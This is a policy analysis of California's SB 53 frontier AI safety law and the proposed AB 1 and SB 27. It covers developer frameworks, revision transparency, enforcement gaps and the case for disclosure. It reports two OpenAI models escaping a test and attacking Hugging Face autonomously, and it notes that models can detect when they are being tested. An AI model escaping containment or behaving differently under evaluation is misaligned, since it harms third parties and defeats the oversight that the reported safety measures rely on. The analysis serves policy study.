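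The Department of Technology must give advice on the definitions every year, first by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favor compute over a more direct measure of danger, because a developer can work out its compute from a training plan but cannot know what a model can do until the model exists.

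A compute threshold is hard for outsiders to verify, though. SB 53 does not require developers to register with the state or publish their training compute, so a company without a published framework might be below the threshold or might be ignoring the law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology, found in July that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had published no safety framework. Outsiders would have to establish how much compute each company had used before they could conclude that any of them broke California's law.

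The revenue test is easier to apply. It counts the combined revenue of the developer and its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls or that share a controlling owner with it. The revenue of an ordinary minority investor in an independent lab therefore does not count. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer that first passed $500 million in 2026 takes on the heavier duties in January 2027.

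According to the report by Ziosi and colleagues, one of the design choices California makes as it implements SB 53 is which companies the law should cover.

### Duties of smaller and larger developers

The table separates what every frontier developer must do from what only large ones must do.

| Duty | Frontier developer with $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each newly released frontier model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
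| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Send Cal OES summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid false or misleading statements | About catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk | The same, and about whether it follows its framework |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

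Smaller frontier developers face no civil penalties under the law, so the main way to enforce it against them is for their employees to sue over retaliation.

### The frontier AI framework

A large developer's framework must cover ten topics. It must describe how the developer decides which abilities would make a model a catastrophic risk and how it tests for them, what safeguards it applies as a result, and how it reviews the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how the developer uses outside assessors, secures unreleased model weights, responds to critical safety incidents and handles risks from internal use. The other topics are how the developer uses national and international standards, how it governs this work internally and how it updates the framework.

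The developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The law sets no danger thresholds and requires no particular test or safeguard. SB 1047 was more demanding here too, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the later law dropped requirements to disclose testing.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company designates as its framework under SB 53, shows how much discretion the law leaves developers. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. It calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory, along with most of its risk tiers for loss of control. It is more definite elsewhere, defining three tiers of ability in cyberattacks and committing not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels until further safeguards have reduced it. But OpenAI decides what level is acceptable,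 and it makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached a new tier.

SB 53 gives no agency the power to approve a framework or send it back for more precision. The attorney general could sue over a framework so thin that it failed to describe one of the ten topics, but Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail required as still to be settled in practice.

### Binding frameworks and voluntary policies

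Anthropic and OpenAI each have two safety policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework later that year. These are the companies' best-known explanations of when they would hold back a dangerous model, but each company now uses its other policy to comply with SB 53.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California and other regulators, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it described as "our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

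Companies have good reasons to keep two documents. A voluntary policy can set out ambitions, cover models below the legal threshold and use its own definitions of risk, while a compliance document can follow the statute topic by topic. But keeping them separate also lets a company choose which of its promises the state can enforce, because the legal duty to follow a published framework does not directly extend to promises that appear only elsewhere.

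### Revising a framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material", and it does not require advance notice or anyone's consent. A developer can therefore remove a promise it finds inconvenient, release a model under the revised framework, and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change.

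A developer that replaces its framework must publicly give a reason, but it does not have to list the specific changes. A general reason can leave readers unaware of many of them, so Anthropic was partly right when it argued in its December announcement that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly".

### Reports on new models and on internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report is short and gives the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Most software companies already publish this much about a product.

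Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their frameworks. They can put all of this in a system card, the technical report that many developers already issue with a model. The summaries are due at release, so outsiders see the results only once the model is available, and no official reviews them first.

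A large developer also has some control over when it must publish a report. Its framework must explain how it decides that a model has been "substantially modified" and needs a new report, so the developer sets that test itself. Sharing a model with another company mainly so that the other company can evaluate it or help develop it does not count as a release.

Cal OES must restrict the summaries of internal-use risks to staff with a specific need to know. The state could learn about models from these summaries long before the public does, but developers have to summarize only the assessments they have made. How often and how thoroughly a company assesses its internal models depends on what it has promised in its framework.

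### Redactions and false statements

Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The act does not give Cal OES or outside researchers a right to see that version, though the attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation.

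These rules apply to text that a developer writes and then redacts. They do not require a developer to justify leaving a detail out of the document in the first place. Since the law asks for descriptions and summaries, companies can usually protect sensitive details by writing in general terms.

The act prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. This applies beyond the required documents, so a blog post or an interview could also break the law. The act exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

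This ban gives some legal weight to voluntary policies. If a company announced that it had applied every safeguard in its voluntary policy to a new model, knowing that it had not, the attorney general could argue that the announcement was a false statement about managing catastrophic risk. It would be much harder to accuse a company that intended to keep a promise and later changed its mind.

### Penalties and who can seek them

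The attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation. The act does not specify how to count violations. If a company skipped a promised safeguard on a model for three months, a court might find one violation or many, so the maximum penalty for a long breach is hard to predict.

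Only the attorney general can sue, so a competitor, customer or advocacy group can do no more than complain to that office. The penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties and does not authorize a court to stop a release or order a developer to withdraw a model.

### What developers published in the first year

By the summer of 2026, all five companies that the San Francisco Public Press identified as covered by the law had published a safety framework. The dates in the table come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study that collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks. The grades are the Future of Life Institute's July grades for safety frameworks.

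| Developer | Main documents | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025, with three revisions by July 2026); voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy | B- |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026); voluntary Preparedness Framework (revised April 2025) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework (revised April 2026) | C |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (April 2026) | C- |
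| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (December 2025, revised June 2026) | D |

The timing suggests that legal deadlines had some effect. Anthropic published its compliance framework 13 days before SB 53 took effect. On 30 December, xAI replaced its "Risk Management Framework" with a document whose title closely matches the statute's term. The Future of Life Institute noticed that the five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, so it is hard to separate California's influence from the EU's.

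The institute based its grades on public documents and companies' survey answers gathered up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The framework grade rests on four indicators, which cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks and how it governs the whole process. The reviewers could weight the indicators as they chose. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which sponsored SB 53.

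The experts graded against their own view of good practice, which is much stricter than the statute, so grades such as xAI's D and Anthropic's B- do not show whether a company complied with the law. The written criticisms are more informative. The institute found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions, and that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. SB 53 permits most of these weaknesses, as long as the company describes its approach.

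### How openly developers changed their promises

Zhu asked whether the public could follow the changes between versions, and traced 710 commitments across twelve successive pairs. Zhu marked a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its strength or the consequence of a test result, then checked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation of the revision would learn of each change.

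In the eight pairs where developers had published an explanation, they did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes. In about half of those cases they mentioned the general subject but not what had changed, and in the rest they did not mention the subject. Across all twelve pairs, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers left 70% of the weakened commitments unidentified, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

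SB 53's requirement to justify changes has not produced an obvious improvement. The share of unidentified changes was 60% in the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law failed, and they mix documents that California regulates with voluntary policies and material from Naver, a Korean company. Language models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. When other models repeated part of the work, they often disagreed about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partly. They agreed more closely on the overall direction, so the finding that most changes weakened commitments is more reliable than the exact figure of 64%.

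Meta's old framework barred the release of any model that tests placed in its "high" risk category. In April 2026 Meta changed the rule to allow release with sufficient safeguards, and said so plainly in its changelog. Anthropic's compliance framework also has a changelog, but the company has taken down the three earlier versions, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

The most serious case under SB 53 may be xAI's revision of June 2026. Zhu counted 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. One replaced a numerical limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a particular test with a general promise to apply criteria for acceptable risk. Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other explanation from xAI, and the study came out in September, after the 30 days had passed. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and the company may have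 published a justification that Zhu missed. If it did not publish one, the attorney general would have a fairly simple case, because it is easier to prove that a document is missing than that a company broke a safety promise.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and CEO Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging OpenAI, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

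OpenAI denied breaking the law, according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert judgment.

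Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have fixed any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI's weakest point is the timing of its clarification. If a developer can settle the meaning of a promise in the same report that announces the release, the promise does little to restrain it. But the attorney general would still have to persuade a court that OpenAI's reading was wrong, which would be difficult without an accepted test for autonomy.

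The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune covered the dispute again in July but reported no outcome.

California's AI safety law did not cover an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The models reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that at least one of them clearly had the autonomy that OpenAI had said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked, and asked where the safeguards were.

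The attack also raised a question about a stronger promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which commits the company to halt development of a model that reaches the "critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Several experts said the models seemed to have reached that level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). Johnston agreed but pointed out a possible loophole, since the definition refers to finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones in this attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models met the standard.

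Even if they did, California probably could not punish OpenAI for failing to halt. By July the company had designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its SB 53 document. That framework describes the top tier of cyber ability in almost the same words as the critical level, but it omits the pledge to stop development and provides only that OpenAI may approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. A lawyer could argue that the two documents belong together, since OpenAI writes that they jointly describe its practices, but the company has plainly tried to keep them separate.

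### Which failures the law can punish

A large developer can disappoint the public in several ways without breaking SB 53. The table shows how the penalty clause would probably apply to each kind of failure.

| What the developer does | Could the attorney general seek a penalty? |
|---|---|
| Breaks a clear promise in its SB 53 framework | Yes |
| Breaks a vague promise in that framework, on one reading of it | Only if a court accepts that reading |
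| Leaves out one of the ten required topics | Yes |
| Covers a topic but promises no particular safeguard | No |
| Weakens a promise and publishes a justification within 30 days | No |
| Makes a material change and publishes no justification | Yes |
| Breaks a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy | Not for the breach itself, but possibly for a false statement about it |

The good-faith exception protects only statements. A developer that sincerely misread its own framework and skipped a required safeguard would still have failed to comply, although a court might impose a smaller penalty. That should encourage companies to write promises they can understand and keep, but it could also encourage them to promise less, since specific commitments create much more legal risk than vague ones. For this reason, Johnston called the legal minimum very low, describing it as little more than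 adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it.

There is one small example of a company moving down to a legal minimum. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying this was "to align with regulatory obligations". Both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice require a yearly review.

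Zhu's broader figures do not show that the law has made developers back away from their commitments faster. Weakened, removed or relocated commitments made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments before January 2026 and 72% afterward. Developers were already weakening their commitments when these were entirely voluntary, and competition between developers is at least as likely a cause as fear of a $1 million penalty.

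## The argument for disclosure before direct control

SB 53 lets developers write their own safety rules, then makes them publish the rules and follow them. California chose this light approach deliberately, and most of the reasoning comes from Newsom's working group. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, did not set out a formal argument, but their case comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

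1. Governments have to make decisions about frontier AI before the evidence on its risks is complete.
2. Developers hold most of the relevant information.
3. They do not disclose enough of it unless the law requires them to.
4. Disclosure lets other people detect bad practice and reward good practice.
5. Disclosure costs little compared with regulating wrongly or missing a real danger.

Therefore, a government should require disclosure first and use what it learns to decide whether to do more.

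The group called its approach "trust but verify". Developers would design their own precautions, because they understand their models best, while outside evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports would give other people ways to check what a company claims. Legislators removed the audits from SB 53 before it reached the governor, so the law relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims.

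### Deciding on incomplete evidence

Early rules for a new technology may turn out to be useless or address the wrong problem, but if officials wait for strong evidence, the harm may arrive first, especially when the technology's abilities improve in sudden jumps. The International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, called this the "evidence dilemma", and the working group based its case on it.

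In June 2025 the evidence differed greatly by type of risk. Bommasani and colleagues listed scams, fake sexual images, bias and privacy violations among the harms AI had clearly already caused. They found partial but growing evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control. Expert estimates of when these dangers could arrive ranged from months to decades. SB 53 deals almost entirely with these less certain risks.

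Some of that uncertainty has since disappeared. In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer and colleagues describe as documented fact that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases, which was hypothetical until recently. This is good evidence that the hacking risk is real, but it is much less informative about biological weapons.

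The working group used the early internet to show the harm that waiting can do. Researchers had warned about weak security since the 1970s, when the network served a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines online. It spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The authorities prosecuted Morris but did not change the network's design, and by the time the internet had become a commercial network, its weaknesses were too expensive to remove.

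The dilemma alone does not favor disclosure, because a state could also learn about AI by paying for research or testing models itself. A disclosure law makes sense only if the companies know things that other people cannot easily find out.

### What developers know

AI companies do know about their models' risks, and much of the working group's evidence that risk was rising came from their publications. In the spring of 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks, and OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but they cannot see the results the company had when it decided to release it.

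A disclosure law can only bring out what a company has already discovered, and developers do not know some important things about their models. Models can often tell when someone is testing them, so a company's own tests may not show how a model will behave in use. A developer that releases its weights cannot see who runs the copies or why. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their technology, and therefore wanted thousands of independent researchers to be free to examine it too.

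### What developers publish without a legal duty

The working group's main evidence that companies disclose too little was the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scorecard that gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public. In the 2024 edition, 14 developers averaged 34% on training data, 31% on how they reduce risks and 15% on the effects of their models after release.

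The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies, which averaged about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The drop exaggerates the change in transparency, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only nine were the same as before, and the researchers deliberately made several harder to satisfy. They also added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, which scored badly.

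But companies became less cooperative. According to Stanford CRFM's own summary of the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, and only 30% did in 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the better performers, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

The table gives the 2025 scores of the five companies that SB 53 was known to cover when Newsom signed it.

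| Subject | Average of all 13 | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI | xAI | Does SB 53 require disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer acquired its data | 31% | 25% | 33% | 33% | 8% | 0% | No |
| Computing power and energy used | 26% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 0% | 11% | No |
| Risks | 32% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0% | Catastrophic risks only |
| Safeguards built into the model | 37% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 80% | 0% | Catastrophic risks only |
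| Who uses the model and for what | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% | 14% | 0% | No |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed most of the safeguard information the index covers when no state law was in force. The case for a legal duty therefore rests more on companies like Meta and xAI, and on the risk that Anthropic and OpenAI will stop disclosing. OpenAI's total score on the index fell by 14 points in a year, and Meta's fell by 29.

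The working group had asked for more openness in five areas: data, safety practices, security, testing before release, and effects after release. SB 53 deals with safety practices, security, and testing. A separate California law requires some disclosure of training data, but the state has done little about effects after release, where the 2024 scores were lowest.

The index is a rough measure. It gives a company as much credit for publishing an organization chart as for publishing its risk thresholds, and it does not test whether a disclosure is true. Rishi Bommasani helped lead the index and was also a lead writer of the working group's report, which relied on it. The scoring itself seems careful, since two people scored each company separately on every indicator and agreed 89% of the time.

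The wide range of scores is more informative than the average. IBM got 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Wan and colleagues infer that secrecy is mostly a company's own choice, since the market neither prevents openness nor forces it. But IBM may have less to lose from disclosure. It said its model cost about $10 million to build, and it does not compete at the frontier, where a rival could learn much more from the details.

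### The tobacco and fossil fuel cases

The working group also looked at industries that had hidden what they knew, including tobacco. By the 1950s medical studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed it. The companies paid for public statements that emphasized uncertainty and supported organizations that kept calling for more study. "Doubt is our product", one executive wrote. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet that smoking might be hazardous, and weak federal rules then displaced stronger state rules. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general for an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion, paid over the next 25 years.

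The oil industry's research was also good. In 1968 the Stanford Research Institute told the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade group, that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. Exxon's researchers later predicted global warming quite accurately while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. In 1980 the trade group published a booklet that played down climate risks, six months after an engineer warned its task force that warming could halt world economic growth.

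These histories are strong evidence that companies may conceal a danger when their profits depend on it, but weaker evidence that a disclosure law would have prevented the harm. The main studies on smoking were public from the start, and the tobacco companies succeeded by confusing people about them. The 1966 label was a disclosure rule, and it achieved little. Bommasani and colleagues concede that transparency is "a necessary but insufficient condition" for informed choices, and they want independent experts to check companies' claims.

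The choice of cases also favors the group's conclusion, since the fears about tobacco and oil turned out to be correct. A fuller comparison would include technologies that alarmed people but proved safe. Some readers of the draft objected that AI companies already publish safety frameworks and test results, which tobacco companies never did. In the final report, the group says it does not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

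Its success stories are seat belts, building codes and pesticides, all regulated mainly through direct requirements rather than disclosure. Carmakers had to install seat belts, California's building code limits the height of a step to 7.5 inches, and farmers may use only pesticides that regulators have approved. These examples would support stricter rules than SB 53's if regulators knew what to require, but nobody has yet worked out comparable safety standards for AI.

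### When disclosure has changed conduct elsewhere

Economists have measured the effects of disclosure rules in other industries, with mixed results. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied a federal rule that made water utilities report contaminants to customers each year. Larger utilities in Massachusetts, which had to mail the report to every household, reduced violations by 30% to 44%.

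The best-known success attributed to disclosure comes from California, but later research casts doubt on it. In 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display their hygiene grades at the door. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurants became cleaner and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that a record salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California shortly before the grades appeared, and that illness then fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Daniel Ho, who led the second study, was later a senior adviser to California's working group.

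Disclosure can also make conduct worse. New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart surgery patients by hospital and surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) found that providers responded by avoiding very sick patients, whose health then suffered. An AI developer that has to publish its test results has a similar reason to avoid tests it might fail.

Pollution is a closer parallel to frontier AI, because most of the people a factory harms are not its customers. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and the reported amounts soon fell sharply. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors, which did not always show a matching fall. The companies' figures for lead and nitric acid also had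 irregular patterns that suggested misreporting.

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) concluded in *Full Disclosure* that disclosure rules work when people can easily use the information in decisions they already make, and companies notice and respond. A diner can read a restaurant's hygiene grade in a second, but an AI company's safety framework runs to many pages and uses the company's own terms and risk levels, so even an expert has trouble comparing two of them. Few people will choose a chatbot by comparing safety frameworks, and doing so would mostly protect strangers rather than the person choosing.

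Bommasani and colleagues hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would improve their practices because everyone could see who had fallen behind, but there is little sign of that so far. Disclosure has worked better as a way to detect broken promises. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise because the promise was public. The most important readers of these disclosures are probably legislators, prosecutors, journalists and the companies' own employees, who are few but can act on a long technical document.

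### The objection that the harm is speculative

Opponents of frontier AI laws argue that the laws place definite burdens on companies to protect the public from events that have never happened and that many experts consider remote. A company has to pay lawyers and engineers to write documents, may reveal something useful to a competitor, and risks a penalty for a mistake.

The working group replied that the burden on companies is small, because they already produce most of the information for their own use, their competitors already know some of it, and companies can give the sensitive parts to the government in confidence. The group also argued that the industry is not yet at the "Pareto frontier", the point beyond which more openness would reduce something else, such as security or innovation. But it did not estimate the cost of compliance, and several people who commented on the draft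 asked it to give costs more attention.

There is a stronger reply, which is that disclosure can be worth buying even if the danger is probably not real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a technology will cause $100 billion of damage, and that strict controls would prevent the damage at a cost of $10 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, so a government with no further information should leave the technology alone. If disclosure would reliably reveal whether the danger was real, the government could pay for controls only in the 5% of cases that needed them:

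value of disclosure = 5% × ($100 billion − $10 billion) = $4.5 billion

If disclosure revealed a real danger only one time in ten, it would still be worth $450 million. A few very large companies can probably describe their precautions for much less than that. Disclosure might also show that the risks are low, which would help opponents of further regulation.

The working group cited a similar calculation for climate change. The Stern Review, commissioned by the British government, estimated that reducing emissions would cost about 1% of world output a year, while inaction would cost at least 5% and perhaps 20%. Nobody has comparable figures for AI. The result also depends on officials noticing a warning and acting in time, and SB 53 does not require them to act on what developers disclose.

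### The objection that disclosure is too weak

Other critics think that publishing documents does too little and may do harm by making people feel safe. The working group discussed this as "transparency washing", a show of openness that changes nothing. It answered that public disclosure lets many people hold a company to account, and that governments should plan how they will use the information. California has no such plan beyond yearly reports and advice on definitions.

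Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, makes a more serious version of the complaint. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* quotes him as saying that AI companies understand their work could be "catastrophically dangerous" but leave out basic precautions because none will risk falling behind. If he is right, the problem is competition between companies that already know the risks. Disclosure would then inform the public without giving any company a reason to slow down.

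Learning first and regulating later also works only if the learning finishes before the danger arrives. Newsweek reported that Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, wrote on X that full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he stressed how uncertain this was. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. This could shorten the time between a warning and a disaster from years to months.

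People who accept these points usually want some form of direct control. Legislators have proposed several in California.

| Form of control | Bill | Who would decide when to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down, as a condition of training it | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Mainly the developer |
| Emergency suspension of training, use or release | AB 1 | Cal OES |
| Limits on computing power for AI research, and delays before a new model can assist with it | SB 27 | Cal OES |
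| Outright moratorium | SB 11 | The legislature, by passing the bill |

### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers, before they began training a covered model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training, the model and any modified versions. It would also have required them to describe in their safety plans when they would do this, and to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that depended on the model.

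By the time the legislature passed the bill, the duty covered only copies under the developer's control. That met the main objection from open-source developers, but it also excluded the most difficult cases. A developer could not have stopped a model running from stolen weights, or one that had copied itself to someone else's computers.

A company that runs its models in its own data centers can usually turn them off already, so most frontier developers could have met the shutdown duty with little extra effort. The duty's main weakness was that the developer would usually decide whether to shut down, and a company might hesitate to cut off millions of paying customers.

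### AB 1 and emergency orders

Under SB 53, the state can only seek financial penalties after a violation. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026 to expand SB 53, would let Cal OES order a developer to suspend the training, use or release of a model. According to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026), the agency could use emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a company disclose information about one.

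The bill would also require developers to assess each frontier model for catastrophic risk before releasing it or using it internally, whereas SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they approach such assessments. The bill would place state-assigned evaluators inside the largest companies as well.

AB 1 would also change which companies the law covers. Mowshowitz reads it as lowering the threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, the figure the EU uses. A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whatever its revenue. A lab that spent this much but had no revenue would have the full set of duties, which SB 53 does not impose on it.

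Bauer-Kahan's main argument is that disclosure has failed its first test. Her office considers it unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face, met the threshold for a report to the state, and much of what the public knows came from companies that chose to share it. This is a good argument for better reporting rules but a less direct one for suspension orders, whose value depends on whether officials could recognize an emergency and respond faster or more wisely than the developer.

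A mistaken order to suspend a model could be very expensive, since hospitals, banks and software companies around the world might lose a system they relied on. Cal OES knows how to coordinate emergency responses, but it is new to judging AI models, and it would often have to decide within hours using information from the company under investigation. The bill provides for a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which might supply some of the missing expertise. Time limits on orders and quick court review would also make sense.

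### SB 27 and limits on computing power

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would apply to the companies' ordinary research as well as to emergencies. Every month, a frontier developer would have to publish how it divided its computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would check the figures. Cal OES could limit the computing power for frontier research, set a minimum for risk reduction, and delay or limit a company's use of new models to automate its own research. Mowshowitz adds that the state might be able to limit how far and how fast a developer's models advance.

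The monthly reports are a form of disclosure and would provide information that companies now mostly keep secret. They might show whether a company that constantly talks about safety spends 2% or 20% of its computing power on it. The limits are a form of direct control and address Adler's complaint about competition. A company that wants to slow down cannot easily do so alone. If every company in the state has to slow down, none loses ground to the others, though all might lose ground to developers abroad.

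Becker says AI capabilities are "outpacing our ability to control" them. White reports that Becker also said conversations with AI companies revealed how frightened they are of where the technology is going. Some of the companies' employees agree. Mowshowitz lists Jason Wolfe of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind among those who welcomed both bills. They were speaking for themselves, and their employers may well disagree.

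An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon liked AB 1 but was unsure about SB 27, because it might limit the fraction of computing power that a company spends on research. Arithmetic supports this concern. The working group cited estimates that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. If a company's total computing power grew that fast, a rule that halved the share for research would set the company back by only six months:

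time lost = log 2 ÷ log 4 = 0.5 years

Half of the larger total would then equal the amount the company previously used for research. A fixed limit on the total would last longer, but officials would have to choose a number and defend it as technology changed.

Companies could also relabel their work. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces some risks and also improves the product, so a developer could plausibly count it as safety work or product work. Companies with many customers could meet a limit on the research share most easily, since serving them increases the total and so lowers the share. A small lab devoted to research, even safety research, might have the most trouble complying.

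Mowshowitz supports SB 27, but a year earlier he would not have endorsed such a bill because he worried that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he came to believe that self-improving AI could be less than a year away. Someone who thinks it is ten years away could accept the rest of the argument and still prefer to start with the monthly reports.

Mowshowitz also expects opponents to call the bills regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. He replies that the bills restrict only frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That answers the usual complaint that a safety law protects large companies from startups. But whichever large company can best shape the details could still gain an advantage, and SB 53 changed a great deal in its last few weeks as companies and other groups negotiated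 over it.

### Prospects under Governor-elect Becerra

Both bills start with unusually strong support. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author of AB 1. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, is sponsoring both bills with Encode and the Secure AI Project. Mowshowitz writes that the bills carry out the recommendations of a recent report by Newsom's administration and in places go beyond them. Microsoft has called for legal limits on the most dangerous AI capabilities and for governments to evaluate advanced models, according to Newsweek, though it has not necessarily endorsed California setting those limits.

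Xavier Becerra's position is less clear. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that both Newsom and Becerra back new rules, but doesn't specify which ones. General support may not mean much, since Newsom said that California needed AI safety rules in the same message in which he vetoed SB 1047. A new governor will hear the same warnings about jobs and investment from an industry now even more important to the state's economy.

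AB 1 is more likely to pass than SB 27, because it builds on a law that companies already follow and its strongest power is for emergencies. A likely compromise would keep the reporting duties from both bills and narrow the state's power to limit research. The draft Great American AI Act could also conflict with the testing and control provisions in the California bills.

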